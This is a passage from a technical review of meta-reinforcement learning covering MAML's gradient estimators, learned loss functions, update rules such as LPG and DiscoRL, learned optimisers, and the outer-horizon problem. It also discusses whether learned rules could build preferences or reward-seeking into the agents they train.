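MAML's formula accounts for how the starting weights affect the data the agent collects, but the program Finn and colleagues used for their reinforcement-learning experiments left this effect out. The program estimated a policy gradient from sampled episodes, then differentiated that estimate again as though the episodes didn't depend on the starting weights.

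The error is easy to see in a game with one move. An agent goes left with probability p and earns 1, or goes right and earns 0. Its expected return is p, so the first derivative is 1 and the second is 0. The policy-gradient estimate is 1/p for an episode that goes left and 0 for one that goes right, so its average is p × 1/p = 1, which is correct. Differentiating 1/p again gives −1/p², which averages −1/p over all episodes. When p is one half, this is −2 instead of 0. The calculation leaves out the effect of p on how often the agent goes left. Including that effect adds 1/p on average, which brings the second derivative back to 0.

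*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) proposed a general fix, which is to multiply each reward by the probability of the random choices that led to it, divided by a frozen copy of that probability. The ratio always equals 1, so it leaves the reward unchanged, but its derivatives contain the missing information. In the game with one move, the ratio is p/p₀, where p₀ is the frozen copy. Its first derivative is 1/p₀ and its second is 0, as required.

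They also examined an alternative that builds a new loss from the gradient estimate and differentiates that loss. In a toy problem where the true second derivative was −4, this gave −2. Newton's method uses the slope and the second derivative to jump to an optimum. In this problem it would reach the optimum in one jump with the correct value, but with −2 each jump lands just as far away on the other side.

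However, the correct estimate is noisy, because in a game of many moves DiCE multiplies together the ratios for every move up to each reward. Rothfuss and colleagues proposed a low-variance curvature estimator (LVC), which keeps only one ratio at a time and multiplies it by the rewards that follow. LVC is biased because it leaves out how changing the probability of one move alters the effect of changing the probability of a later one. Under certain conditions, this bias disappears near a local optimum. In their tests, the relative spread of DiCE's meta-gradients was on average 60% higher than LVC's.

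*Loaded DiCE* (2019) reduces the noise in another way, by subtracting baselines, which are predicted returns. The original DiCE could not use baselines for second derivatives. Tang, Kozuno and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed that all of these estimators come from differentiating an estimate of how well one policy would do, based on data that another policy collected. Keeping more ratios in the product reduces bias but increases noise. They also point out a bias that remains even with DiCE. The Hessian and the adapted weights both depend on the same early episodes, so multiplying two unbiased estimates can still give a biased meta-gradient.

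### Does the credit change behaviour?

Finn and colleagues got good results without the missing term. In one test, a point had to move to a hidden goal in a square. In others, a simulated cheetah or four-legged robot had to run in a given direction or at a given speed. The agents did well after two or three updates, each from a few dozen episodes. Ordinary pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights. But the point's reward was minus its squared distance from the goal, and the cheetah's and robot's rewards depended on their speed at every step. Almost any movement therefore produced useful data, which may be why the error was not obvious.

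Rothfuss and colleagues designed a harder test for exploration. In each task, one of four corners is the goal, and the agent receives no reward until it is close to that corner. The starting policy has to search for the goal so that three updates can turn it into a policy that goes straight there. The original MAML program did not learn to search and failed the task. E-MAML learned a starting policy that took long, random paths, and its adapted policy slightly missed the goal. With LVC, the starting policy visited all four corners in a consistent pattern, and the adapted policy reached the goal.

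Rothfuss and colleagues compared the estimators on six simulated walking and running tasks, using the same simple outer optimiser and at least three runs for each curve. Noise in the estimates mattered more than whether they gave credit for data collection. DiCE learned more slowly than the original MAML estimator, even though MAML's gave no such credit. LVC did best, and MAML and E-MAML performed about equally. The group's complete method, ProMP, combines LVC's curvature estimate with limits on how far each outer update can move the policy. It outperformed the earlier methods on all six tasks.

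Harder exploration problems usually need more than a better meta-gradient. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that many methods add structure, such as separate policies for exploring and for using what the agent has found. *MAME* (2019) replaces the reward in MAML's inner update with a self-supervised objective, which the agent can compute from its own experience. The inner update then need not follow reward, although the outer objective still does.

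### Where MAML stands in 2026

By 2026, MAML was more of a reference point than the leading approach to fast adaptation in reinforcement learning. In their May 2026 survey, Hoppmann and Scholz present it as the first landmark among gradient-based meta-learners. The survey's later landmarks are mostly agents that adapt through memory, ending with DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. Hoppmann and Scholz also list wider uses of meta-learning in robotics, language processing, healthcare with little data per patient, and control systems whose properties change over time.

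MAML still has one advantage over memory-based agents. Beck and colleagues explain that its inner loop is a policy gradient, so under some assumptions it can improve the agent on tasks unlike those in meta-training, which a memory-based agent may not learn at all. But MAML cannot easily adapt after every step and tends to need more experience for each task. It also still needs extra computing resources for second derivatives, although mixed-mode differentiation reduces how much.

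### What the starting weights contain

Finn and colleagues say their method produces only a weight initialisation, which they explain in two ways. The network may have learned features that suit many tasks, so small changes are enough to put them to use. Or the losses may be sensitive to the weights at that point, so a short gradient step changes behaviour a lot.

Neither account requires the starting weights to represent reward or training. In the example with two tasks, the starting weight is 0.1. MAML arrives at this value even though it performs badly on the steep task, because a later update will correct it, but the number doesn't represent that update.

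The same is true of the policy that tours the four corners. A fixed habit of visiting each corner would produce the same behaviour as a plan to give up reward now and earn more later. MAML's training reinforces that habit because the resulting data leads to good updates. The policies in Finn and colleagues' experiments take the state as input and produce actions. Reward affects them only through the update formula, so with frozen weights the agent would behave the same way whatever reward it received.

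As Beck and colleagues note, MAML's outer objective also typically includes only the returns of the last policy that the inner loop produces, so earlier reward has no value of its own. In the corner task, stopping at the first sign of reward could still be a good strategy, because that reward identifies the goal. In the game with moves worth 1 and −1, getting 1 on the first move has no advantage over getting −1.

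MAML could still produce a reward-seeking agent. A large network that received information about what each task rewards might contain a general procedure for obtaining reward, which a small update might then direct at a new task. If such a network learned faster than one with only task-specific habits, MAML would favour it. The experiments above do not test this, because their policies are small and their tasks differ only in things like the goal, the direction or the physics of a simulated body.

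## What do learned loss functions, update rules and optimisers contain?

MAML learns an agent's initial weights and keeps a hand-written update formula. Other methods start each agent from fresh weights and learn the formula, which can then train agents that were not part of meta-training, sometimes with different networks and in different games.

An ordinary update computes a loss, differentiates it and passes the gradient to an optimiser, which changes the weights. A learned network can replace the loss function or the optimiser. It can also supply targets for everything the agent outputs, which makes it a full reinforcement-learning update rule.

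| Learned part | What goes in | What comes out | Outer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss function | A stretch of experience and the policy's outputs | One number for the agent to lower | Evolution strategies or meta-gradients |
| Update rule | Rewards and the agent's own outputs | Targets for those outputs | Mostly meta-gradients |
| Optimiser | The gradient for a weight and its recent history | The change in that weight | Meta-gradients or evolution strategies |

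### Learned loss functions

If the loss network's weights were random, gradient steps on its output would change the Catch paddle's policy arbitrarily. The outer optimiser adjusts the loss network until agents that lower its output also catch pellets.

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (EPG; Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) does this with evolution strategies, comparing the rewards of agents trained on slightly different loss networks. Two later methods use meta-gradients instead. *Meta-Learning via Learned Loss* (Chebotar, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced ML3, and *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) introduced MetaGenRL.

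EPG, ML3 and MetaGenRL all used simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. According to *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the losses from EPG and ML3 carried over only to tasks similar to those in meta-training, while MetaGenRL's loss could also train agents on MuJoCo tasks not used in meta-training. All three methods still relied on a value function, a prediction of future return that researchers had long built into reinforcement learning algorithms.

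A learned loss can also contain facts about a task. Chebotar and colleagues used extra information to shape the loss during meta-training. New agents could then learn from that loss without the environment providing the information.

Some learned losses replace much less. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods, including LPO (learned policy optimisation, 2022). LPO builds on PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that penalises updates for changing the policy too much, and learns only the penalty. The penalty's inputs are the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and the action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than predicted. The penalty cannot be negative, and both it and its slope must be zero when the policy has not changed. Each update therefore still begins by making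 actions with a positive advantage more likely, and the learned penalty controls how far that goes.

### A full update rule

FRODO, the method from the Catch experiment, learns its target within a single lifetime of the agent it trains, so the target can change as the agent improves. On Atari, its median score eventually passed that of a strong actor-critic baseline. LPG, also from 2020, trains one update rule over many lifetimes in different environments, so that the rule can then stay fixed and train new agents in other environments.

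An agent under LPG has two outputs in each state. One is an ordinary policy. The other is a prediction vector y of 30 positive numbers that add up to 1, to which the designers gave no meaning. The rule itself is an LSTM, a type of network with memory, which works backwards through 20 steps of play. At each step its inputs are

- the reward, and whether the episode ended
- the discount factor
- the probability that the policy gave to the action it took
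- the prediction vectors for the present state and the next one.

For each step it returns a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ. The agent's weights then move in the direction

π̂ · ∇ log π(a | s) − α_y · ∇ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ).

The first term is the simple policy gradient with π̂ in place of the return, so a positive π̂ makes the action more likely. The second term moves the prediction towards its target. KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and α_y sets how strongly the prediction is moved.

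LPG's inputs don't include the observation or which action was taken. LPG therefore works for any game and any set of moves, but it cannot directly recognise a particular object on the screen. The DeepMind team also reset the LSTM's memory at the end of each episode. In early trials, this improved transfer to new environments by making patterns specific to one environment harder to exploit.

### Training on toy worlds

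The 15 training environments come in three families of five. In the first family, the agent moves around a small grid and collects objects worth 1 or −1, some of which reappear later or end the episode. The second is similar, except that the objects' positions change between episodes. The third is a chain in which the first action determines whether the agent receives 1 or −1 at the end, up to 50 steps later. Some chains add random rewards along the way, and one adds 20 irrelevant bits to the observation.

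The prediction vector matters in the chain because an update covers only 20 steps, so the stretch that contains the decisive action may contain no reward. A good rule can pass information about the reward back in stages. It can first train the agent to output one pattern in the states before a reward of 1 and a different pattern in the states before a reward of −1. A later update may cover a stretch from the middle of the chain that ends in a state where the agent already outputs the pattern for 1. The rule can then train the agent to output that pattern in the earlier states of the stretch too. Eventually the patterns reach the states just after the first action, and the rule can raise or lower that action's probability without any reward in the stretch. This is bootstrapping, which also emerged in FRODO, but here the outer optimiser has to find both a code for the predictions and a way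 to use it. A code has no effect on play, and so cannot increase reward, until the rule uses it.

Meta-training was correspondingly unstable. The outer objective is the return at the end of a lifetime, but memory limits forced the team to compute meta-gradients over five updates at a time. They ran 960 lifetimes in parallel for a total of about ten billion steps, which took roughly a day on 16 TPU cores (Google's chips for machine learning). They added penalties for overconfident predictions and very large targets, and let each environment find its own learning rate, because a rule that made suitable steps in one environment could otherwise make far too large ones in another. Removing any of these measures clearly reduced performance.

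LPG did better than A2C, a standard actor-critic method, on most of the training environments. A variant that learned only π̂, and used an ordinary value function instead of the free predictions, did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the outer optimiser to determine what the agent should predict.

### What the predictions turned out to encode

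To find out what the 30 numbers meant, the team fixed a policy in a grid world and let LPG update only the predictions. Some of the numbers became large near rewarding objects and then at neighbouring positions, much as true values do. The team then trained a small network to recover the true value of each state from its prediction vector. With the discount factor of 0.995 that LPG had used, the recovered values were almost as accurate as those from TD(λ), a classic method for learning a value function. They were also accurate for discount factors down to 0.9, where the single number TD(λ) learns was of little help, so the vector held information about reward at several distances.

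The method doesn't guarantee that such predictions converge. But in tests on 128 grid worlds, two different random starting vectors became almost identical after enough updates, so the predictions had a stable meaning that no one had specified.

### From toy worlds to Atari

The team then applied the rule to 57 Atari games without further meta-training. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports that LPG agents exceeded human scores on 14 of them, although the rule's meta-training had included nothing similar. LPG performed worse than A2C overall. It beat A2C on Tutankham, but learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a poor strategy on Yars' Revenge. The team did adapt the rule to Atari somewhat, by using scores on Breakout and Boxing to choose its best version and settings, and by adding a baseline to the update.

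The number of games played above human level rose as the team added training environments, particularly the delayed chains. The team took this as a sign that a small, well-chosen set of problems might be enough to produce a general algorithm. They also warned that a rule learned from data may pick up unintended biases from its training environments.

### DiscoRL

DeepMind's successor to LPG, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and replaced the toy worlds with much more complex environments. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-network that begins with random weights, and so as a random update rule. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn from this shared network, and the meta-gradient from their performance gradually makes the rule useful. As in LPG, each agent makes extra predictions whose meaning the rule determines.

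Oh and colleagues meta-trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They tested it on ProcGen, a set of arcade games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat the state of the art or was competitive with it on a number of these benchmarks. It also worked for agents with far more weights and data than those in meta-training, and it improved as the training environments became more numerous, varied and complex.

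The learned predictions differed from the values that LPG had rediscovered. They identified events a moderate time ahead, including large rewards and the future entropy of the agent's policy (how varied its choice of actions will be). An ordinary value function does not predict this entropy.

Discovering these rules took far more computation than discovering LPG. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, which is 320 times LPG's core-hours, on a later generation of chip. Finding the best version of Disco57 took about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or about 34 billion in total.

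### Independent tests of the released rule

In a small comparison, Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested Disco103, using the weights DeepMind published, against DQN and GREMLIN. DQN is a human-designed method from 2015 that learns how much future reward to expect from each action. GREMLIN is a rule that Gaspard meta-trained with DiscoRL's procedure on 16 games made from random neural networks, using about 616 GPU-hours. The table shows the average return of five new agents after four million steps.

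| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of six games, and on Breakout it hardly improved on an untrained rule. This does not contradict DeepMind's results, which came from large networks that learned from images over 200 million steps. Gaspard's agents were small networks whose input in the four Atari games was the console's 128 bytes of memory. Although results also varied widely between agents, the comparison suggests that a learned rule's advantage depends on conditions like those it was trained for. *GREMLIN* reports only one meta-training run, but it shows that even randomly generated games can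 improve a rule. Its learned rule did better than the untrained rule on all 26 games tested, although DQN did better still on most of them.

Unlike LPG, Disco103 has a memory that persists from one update to the next throughout an agent's lifetime. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested the effect of resetting this memory to zero after every update. In Catch, where a perfect score is 1, the intact rule scored at least 0.8 when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. With the memory reset, it did so only for multipliers from one to a thousand, so the memory evidently helps the rule cope with very small rewards.

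Luo also gave new agents a memory taken from another agent's training. With rewards at a thousandth of their usual size, a memory from training at the same scale led to scores of about 0.9. A memory from training with rewards a million times larger led to a score of 0.53 if it could then change as usual, and 0.02 if Luo restored it after every update. A transferred memory can therefore greatly lower an agent's score when it doesn't fit the new task.

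Other results were less favourable to Disco103. It seemed to recover faster than DQN when Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions, but the advantage disappeared when both methods stored the same amount of past experience. In an exploration test with a single distant reward, Disco103, A2C and DQN all reached the same maximum depth. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) found that Disco103 reacts differently from a standard method when its partners are also learning.

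### Learned optimisers

A learned optimiser acts at the last stage, after the gradient has been computed. In plain gradient descent, a weight with gradient g changes by −αg. A learned optimiser instead changes it by m(g, h), where m is a network and h summarises earlier gradients. *Learning to Learn by Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) used a small LSTM for m. The same LSTM weights are used for every weight in the inner network, but each inner weight has its own memory. Sharing the LSTM weights keeps the optimiser small and lets it train networks of any size. The outer objective is the inner network's loss during training, and the outer optimiser lowers it by differentiating through a run of updates.

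VeLO (2022) applied the idea at a much larger scale, training on a wide variety of tasks and using thousands of TPU-months. The aim was an optimiser that people could use without first searching for a learning rate.

Neither optimiser was designed for agents, whose data change as their behaviour changes. OPEN (2024), another of the methods in the comparison by Goldie and colleagues, was. For each weight, its inputs include

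- the weight's current value
- its gradient under PPO's objective, and averages of past gradients over six timescales
- how far training has progressed, and how long the present batch of data has been in use
- how inactive the neuron that the weight feeds into has become
- how deep in the network the weight lies.

OPEN uses a measure of inactivity because agents often lose the ability to learn new things as their neurons become inactive. It also adds a little randomness to its updates, which makes the agent explore. Evolution strategies train OPEN to maximise the return that agents earn at the end of their own training.

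### How best to learn a rule

Goldie and colleagues compared five ways to produce a learned algorithm. The standard way is to train a neural network directly, with evolution strategies or meta-gradients. The second and third are to train another network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the original, which researchers call distillation. The fourth, symbolic distillation, is to search for a mathematical formula that imitates the network. The fifth is to ask a language model to write the algorithm as code, run the code, report the score back and ask for a better version.

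They applied these methods to LPO, LPG, OPEN and a simpler optimiser whose only inputs were weights, gradients and momentum. They measured how agents performed in the environments used for meta-training and in unfamiliar ones. They summarised the results as follows.

| Method | Extra experience needed | Training time | Running time | Interpretability | Scales to complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
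| Direct training of a network | High | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Distillation, same size | None | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distillation, smaller | None | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | None | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
| Proposals from a language model | Low | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

The language model did best with few, familiar inputs. Its versions of LPO were the weakest in the environments used for meta-training but the strongest in unfamiliar ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO, which people designed for general use. It also found by far the best simple optimiser. It failed with OPEN's longer list of inputs, and many of its programs produced errors. When it started from Adam, a popular hand-written optimiser, its best result for a version of OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam. This optimiser still beat the trained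 network in unfamiliar environments, which suggests the network adapted too closely to its training games. The team could not use a language model for LPG, because no existing algorithm provides a natural starting point.

Distillation into a network of the same size often slightly improved performance in unfamiliar environments and required few extra resources, but it failed for the version of OPEN with memory. Symbolic distillation rarely helped, although earlier work had suggested that formulas would generalise better than networks.

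These results have some limits. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each algorithm only once because of the expense. They tuned a learning rate for the language model's algorithms in every environment, including the test environments, a step the trained networks did not need. The language model was o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, so its trouble with long lists of inputs may not apply to later models.

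Goldie and colleagues assess interpretability partly because it matters for safety. A person can read a program written by a language model, along with the model's explanation of each step. LPG has about 200,000 weights and OPEN about 1,000, and nobody can tell from the weights what either rule encourages. Evidence about what such rules encourage has to come from their inputs and the agents they train.

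### Where a preference could reside

A learned rule outputs a loss, a target or a weight change, and the agent chooses the actions. The switch test from the first section, which offers reward without the task, therefore applies to the agent and not to the rule that trained it. But the rule can affect what the agent pursues, and since one rule can train many agents, any bias it introduces could appear in all of them.

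A small calculation separates this from merely speeding up learning. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option that always pays 0.4, or a risky one that pays 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Let p be the probability of the risky option and let one weight set the odds. If the rule multiplies the policy gradient by π̂, the average change in that weight is proportional to

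p(1 − p) · (average π̂ for risky − average π̂ for safe).

| Rule | Average π̂, risky | Average π̂, safe | Difference | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π̂ is the reward | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Risky |
| π̂ is twice the reward | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Risky, twice as fast |
| π̂ is the reward, with losses doubled | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.15 | Safe |

If a learned rule doubles all rewards, the agent learns faster but eventually makes the same choice. If it doubles only the negative rewards, the agent becomes cautious and gets less reward overall. The outer objective measures actual reward, so the outer optimiser would correct this distortion if the training games included choices where such caution reduces reward. If they never did, the distorted rule could get the same outer score as an undistorted one, and the distortion could remain.

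The preferences a rule can contain depend largely on its inputs. A loss function that takes in observations and actions could store a preference for a particular outcome. If every training game rewarded catching pellets, a loss that favoured moving towards pellets would do well, and its agents would still learn to catch pellets in a game that rewarded dodging them. The losses that work only on tasks close to their training tasks may contain such a preference. A learned reward function, which other researchers have used to store knowledge about exploration, could store a preference even more directly.

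LPG is much less able to encode such a preference, because it doesn't take observations as input and so can't directly favour pellets. It could still contain a preference for certain patterns of reward, like the aversion to losses above, or for more or less predictable behaviour. Training on varied games also makes a fixed preference for one outcome less useful. In Gaspard's random games, half of the reward depended on matching a random strategy that differed from game to game, so a rule could not score well by favouring any single strategy.

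DiscoRL's lasting memory is another place where a bias could be stored, since it could retain what earned reward earlier in a lifetime. In one test, Luo reversed the sign of the reward partway through training, so that what had earned reward now lost it. Agents trained with Disco103 finished with scores close to 1 on the new task, whether or not the rule's memory was frozen. Any bias towards the old outcome was therefore too weak to outweigh the new rewards. This is limited evidence, because A2C also scored close to 1, and a rule could have other biases that reversing the sign would not reveal.

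These results also do not show that the agents pursue reward. If an agent sees only the state of the game, reward can affect it only through its updates, as with MAML's policies, so it would not have responded to the reversal if training had stopped beforehand. DiscoRL's agents' predictions of large rewards show that their networks represent something about future reward, but not that the agents pursue it, because the rule can use those predictions to compute better updates even if they play no part in choosing actions.

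A learned optimiser is further removed from the task than a learned loss or update rule. OPEN's inputs include neither rewards nor observations, and reward reaches it only through the gradient of an objective that people wrote. But networks with different weights can earn the same reward, and the optimiser influences which of them training produces. In Catch, one network might choose its moves by tracking the pellet and another by predicting the reward for each move. An optimiser that changed deep layers more than shallow ones might produce one of these networks more often than the other. Hand-written optimisers have such tendencies too, but a learned optimiser's tendencies are selected by the outer optimiser for the reward that agents earn after training.

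## How many updates ahead does the outer optimiser take into account?

The outer horizon is the number of updates whose effects an outer optimiser takes into account, and it limits which traits the optimiser can favour. For example, pursuing reward might help an agent only after many updates. An optimiser with a horizon of one update would then give that trait no credit, while one with a horizon of a thousand might give it some.

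Researchers often describe a method as "non-myopic" about updates, which can mean that it takes only two updates into account. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* calls an outer loss non-myopic if it is measured after two or more updates rather than one. The paper tests horizons from 1 to 50 updates, whereas a full training run can have tens of thousands.

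### What a short window leaves out

Differentiating through a whole lifetime usually takes too much memory, so most methods truncate the calculation. The inner learner trains as usual, but the outer optimiser differentiates through only a window of K updates. It treats the weights at the start of the window as fixed, although η helped produce them, and it ignores any reward earned after the window ends. If a lifetime has 1,000 updates and the window covers updates 501 to 505, the meta-gradient leaves out how η shaped the first 500 updates and how it will affect the last 495.

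These omissions can reverse the direction of the meta-gradient. In Catch, the meta-gradient might raise the bonus for varied moves if the window is a thousand updates long, but would tend to lower it if the window is only five, because the extra exploration has no time to improve the agent's play. Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* that most methods assume that what helps over K updates will help for the rest of the agent's lifetime.

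### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, tested this assumption on learning rates and found that it fails badly. An example with two weights shows why. Suppose the loss is lowest when both weights are 0. The first weight is already at 0, but its loss, ½θ₁², is steep and its gradients are noisy, as if its target moved at random with a variance of 1 at each update. The second weight is at 10, and its loss, ½ · 0.01 · θ₂², is shallow and has no noise. Both weights share one learning rate.

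A high learning rate immediately raises the loss, because it makes the first weight jump around. But the second weight moves at a useful speed only if the learning rate is high.

| Learning rate | Expected loss after 1 update | Expected loss after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 for 900 updates, then 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.013 |

The loss starts at 0.5. A learning rate of 0.01 is best for a horizon of one update but far too low for a run of 1,000 updates. Choosing the best one-step rate again before every update would hardly help, as the final loss would still be above 0.3.

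Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and momentum on a problem of this kind with 1,000 weights and 250 updates. Choosing the best settings for just the next update each time led to a final loss of 63.86, which was worse than the 42.19 reached with the best fixed settings. A schedule optimised for the loss after all 250 updates reached 4.25. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 updates and then lowered it.

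The bias arises only with both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues showed that, without noise, one-step tuning is as good as any schedule on such problems. The same is true of learning without momentum if curvature and noise are equal in every direction. Neural network training usually has both noise and uneven curvature.

They then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using learning-rate schedules optimised for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 updates. After 20,000 updates, the schedule tuned for 100 had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for 20,000. In another test, the outer optimiser adjusted the settings during training with a horizon of five updates. The learning rate quickly fell to very small values, whatever its starting value, and progress became very slow. Using the same batch of data for all five updates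 removed the noise from the lookahead but led to learning rates so high that training became unstable.

A better outer optimiser doesn't solve this. In early trials, Wu and colleagues found that a weak outer optimiser sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well. Improving it would have lowered the outer loss but made the network train worse.

These experiments used supervised learning and tuned only two settings, though Wu and colleagues point out that a learned optimiser could implicitly contain a learning-rate schedule. The bias does not affect few-shot learning, which MAML is designed for, because the learner really does get only a few updates there.

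### Why long windows fail

A longer window is the obvious remedy, but memory limits its length, and the meta-gradient can become useless even when there is enough memory to compute it.

By the chain rule, the effect of an early change on the final weights is a product of factors, one for each update in between. For a single weight with curvature h and learning rate α, the factor is 1 − αh. If αh is 0.1, the factor is 0.9, and after 100 updates only 0.003% of the change is left. If αh is 2.1, the factor is −1.1, so each update overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight farther from it than before. After 100 updates, the change is almost 14,000 times larger. In a network, the factors are matrices, which can shrink a change in some directions and magnify it in others. Training can then become chaotic, so that a tiny difference in η leads to a completely different network.

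Metz and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, using a learned optimiser that trained a small network on handwritten digits. They changed the optimiser's weights slightly along one direction and plotted the network's average loss. The curve was smooth for short runs, but parts of it became jagged for longer ones, although nothing in the experiment was random. At some settings, the variance of the meta-gradient grew exponentially with the number of updates, while at others it grew only modestly. Metz and colleagues chose this direction from ten candidates because it showed the problem clearly. Many random directions gave flat curves without the problem.

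A jagged curve can still have a clear overall shape. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with a wide bowl covered in ripples:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1.

The ripples are never more than 0.1 high, but they get steeper as w grows. When w is 1,000, their slope can reach about 32, while the bowl's slope at x = 5 is only 0.1. The exact derivative therefore describes the nearest ripple and gives almost no information about which direction leads to the bottom of the bowl.

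### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid the problem because they do not differentiate through training. If F is the score of a learner trained with slightly altered meta-parameters, the estimated direction of improvement is the average of

F(η + σε) · ε/σ,

where ε is a random direction and σ is the size of the alteration. The method in effect smooths the curve over a distance of about σ, which removes ripples narrower than that. In the bowl example, the variance of this estimate stayed constant as the ripples became steeper, while the variance of the ordinary gradient kept growing. With gentle ripples, the ordinary gradient was the more precise of the two.

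The score can cover a whole lifetime, and it includes effects a meta-gradient often omits, such as how η changed the experience the agent collected. However, each run gives only one score for all the meta-parameters together, so the number of runs needed grows with the number of meta-parameters. OPEN is therefore a much easier case than LPG, which has about 200 times as many weights.

### Bootstrapped meta-learning

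Flennerhag and colleagues extend the horizon in another way. Their method differentiates through a short window but takes its target from further ahead. One outer update has four steps:

1. Run K inner updates with the current η, keeping what is needed to differentiate through them.
2. Continue for another L − 1 updates under the same rule, then take one ordinary gradient step on the outer objective. The resulting weights are the target.
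3. Measure the distance between the policy after the first K updates and the target policy.
4. Change η to reduce that distance, treating the target as fixed.

In symbols, with θ_K for the weights after K updates, θ̃ for the target and μ for the distance, the update is

η ← η − β ∇_η μ(θ̃, θ_K(η)).

The outer optimiser adjusts η so that K updates take the learner closer to where it would otherwise be after K + L updates. Flennerhag and colleagues compare this to bootstrapping in ordinary reinforcement learning. The method reduces to the standard meta-gradient when L = 1 and it uses plain gradient steps and the squared distance between weights.

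The final gradient step is the only part of the target that comes directly from the outer objective. Without it, the method would train the learner to reach its own future state sooner, whether or not that state was any good, and Flennerhag and colleagues found that this could make training degenerate. Even with the final step, the target shows only where the current η leads, not whether a different η would start more slowly and finish higher. The method therefore accounts for later updates less fully than an outer optimiser that compares complete runs.

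Flennerhag and colleagues tested bootstrapping in a small grid world with two objects, one worth 1 and the other −1. The values swapped every 100,000 steps, so the agent had to start exploring again after each swap. The outer optimiser tuned the bonus for varied moves. Longer windows showed no clear benefit for standard meta-gradients, but they did help bootstrapping, which with K = 1 and L = 7 did better than differentiating through eight updates. Performance also fell when the horizon was too long, because the bonus adapted too slowly.

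The main test used the 57 Atari games and the 2020 self-tuning version of IMPALA. Only the outer objective changed. The table gives the median score after 200 million frames, over three runs, with human play at 100%.

| Outer objective | Median score |
|---|---|
| Standard meta-gradient, K = 1 | about 350% |
| Bootstrapped, K = 1, L = 1, matching policies | about 500% |
| The same, also matching value predictions | about 520% |
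| Bootstrapped, K = 1, L = 4 | about 610% |

Flennerhag and colleagues attribute only about 30% of this gain to the longer target, with 45% coming from a better optimiser for the target's gradient step and 25% from how the method measures distance. They also changed the limit on gradient size when they raised L to 4. The method was 20% slower than the standard one with K = L = 1, but much faster than differentiating through four updates.

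Because the distance depends on the policy, the method can also tune settings that don't appear in the inner loss. In the grid world, it learned how often the agent should make a random move, and the learned rate beat the best fixed rate.

### Bias and variance

A longer window reduces one source of error but makes the estimate noisier. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues measured both effects in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022). They also studied the sampling correction, the term that gives credit for data collection. MAML's original program left this term out, as do most meta-gradient methods for long lifetimes, including LPG and the bootstrapped method.

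Vuorio and colleagues' main test was a bandit, a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The outer optimiser set two learning rates, one for the early part of the lifetime and one for the late part. With only these two meta-parameters, they could find the true meta-gradient by changing each one slightly and measuring the result.

The learning rates settled at their best values when the meta-gradient included the sampling correction and drifted away from them when it didn't, even with a window covering the whole lifetime. DiCE, which supplies the true second derivative of the expected return, did not prevent the drift. Vuorio and colleagues show that this derivative is the wrong one for a meta-gradient, because a learner updates on the episodes it happened to collect, rather than taking the expected update. Ordinary differentiation gives the correct derivative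 of the actual update. In the earlier game with one move, an agent that went left makes an update proportional to 1/p, which does shrink as p rises. The sampling correction separately accounts for p's effect on how often the agent goes left.

Longer windows and a stronger sampling correction usually reduced bias. With a truncated window, however, the correction is itself biased, and at some settings it made the total error worse. Both changes also increased variance steeply. The full estimate, with a window of 79 updates and the complete correction, had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than an uncorrected estimate over one update. Part of that difference arose because the one-update gradients were about ten times smaller than the true ones.

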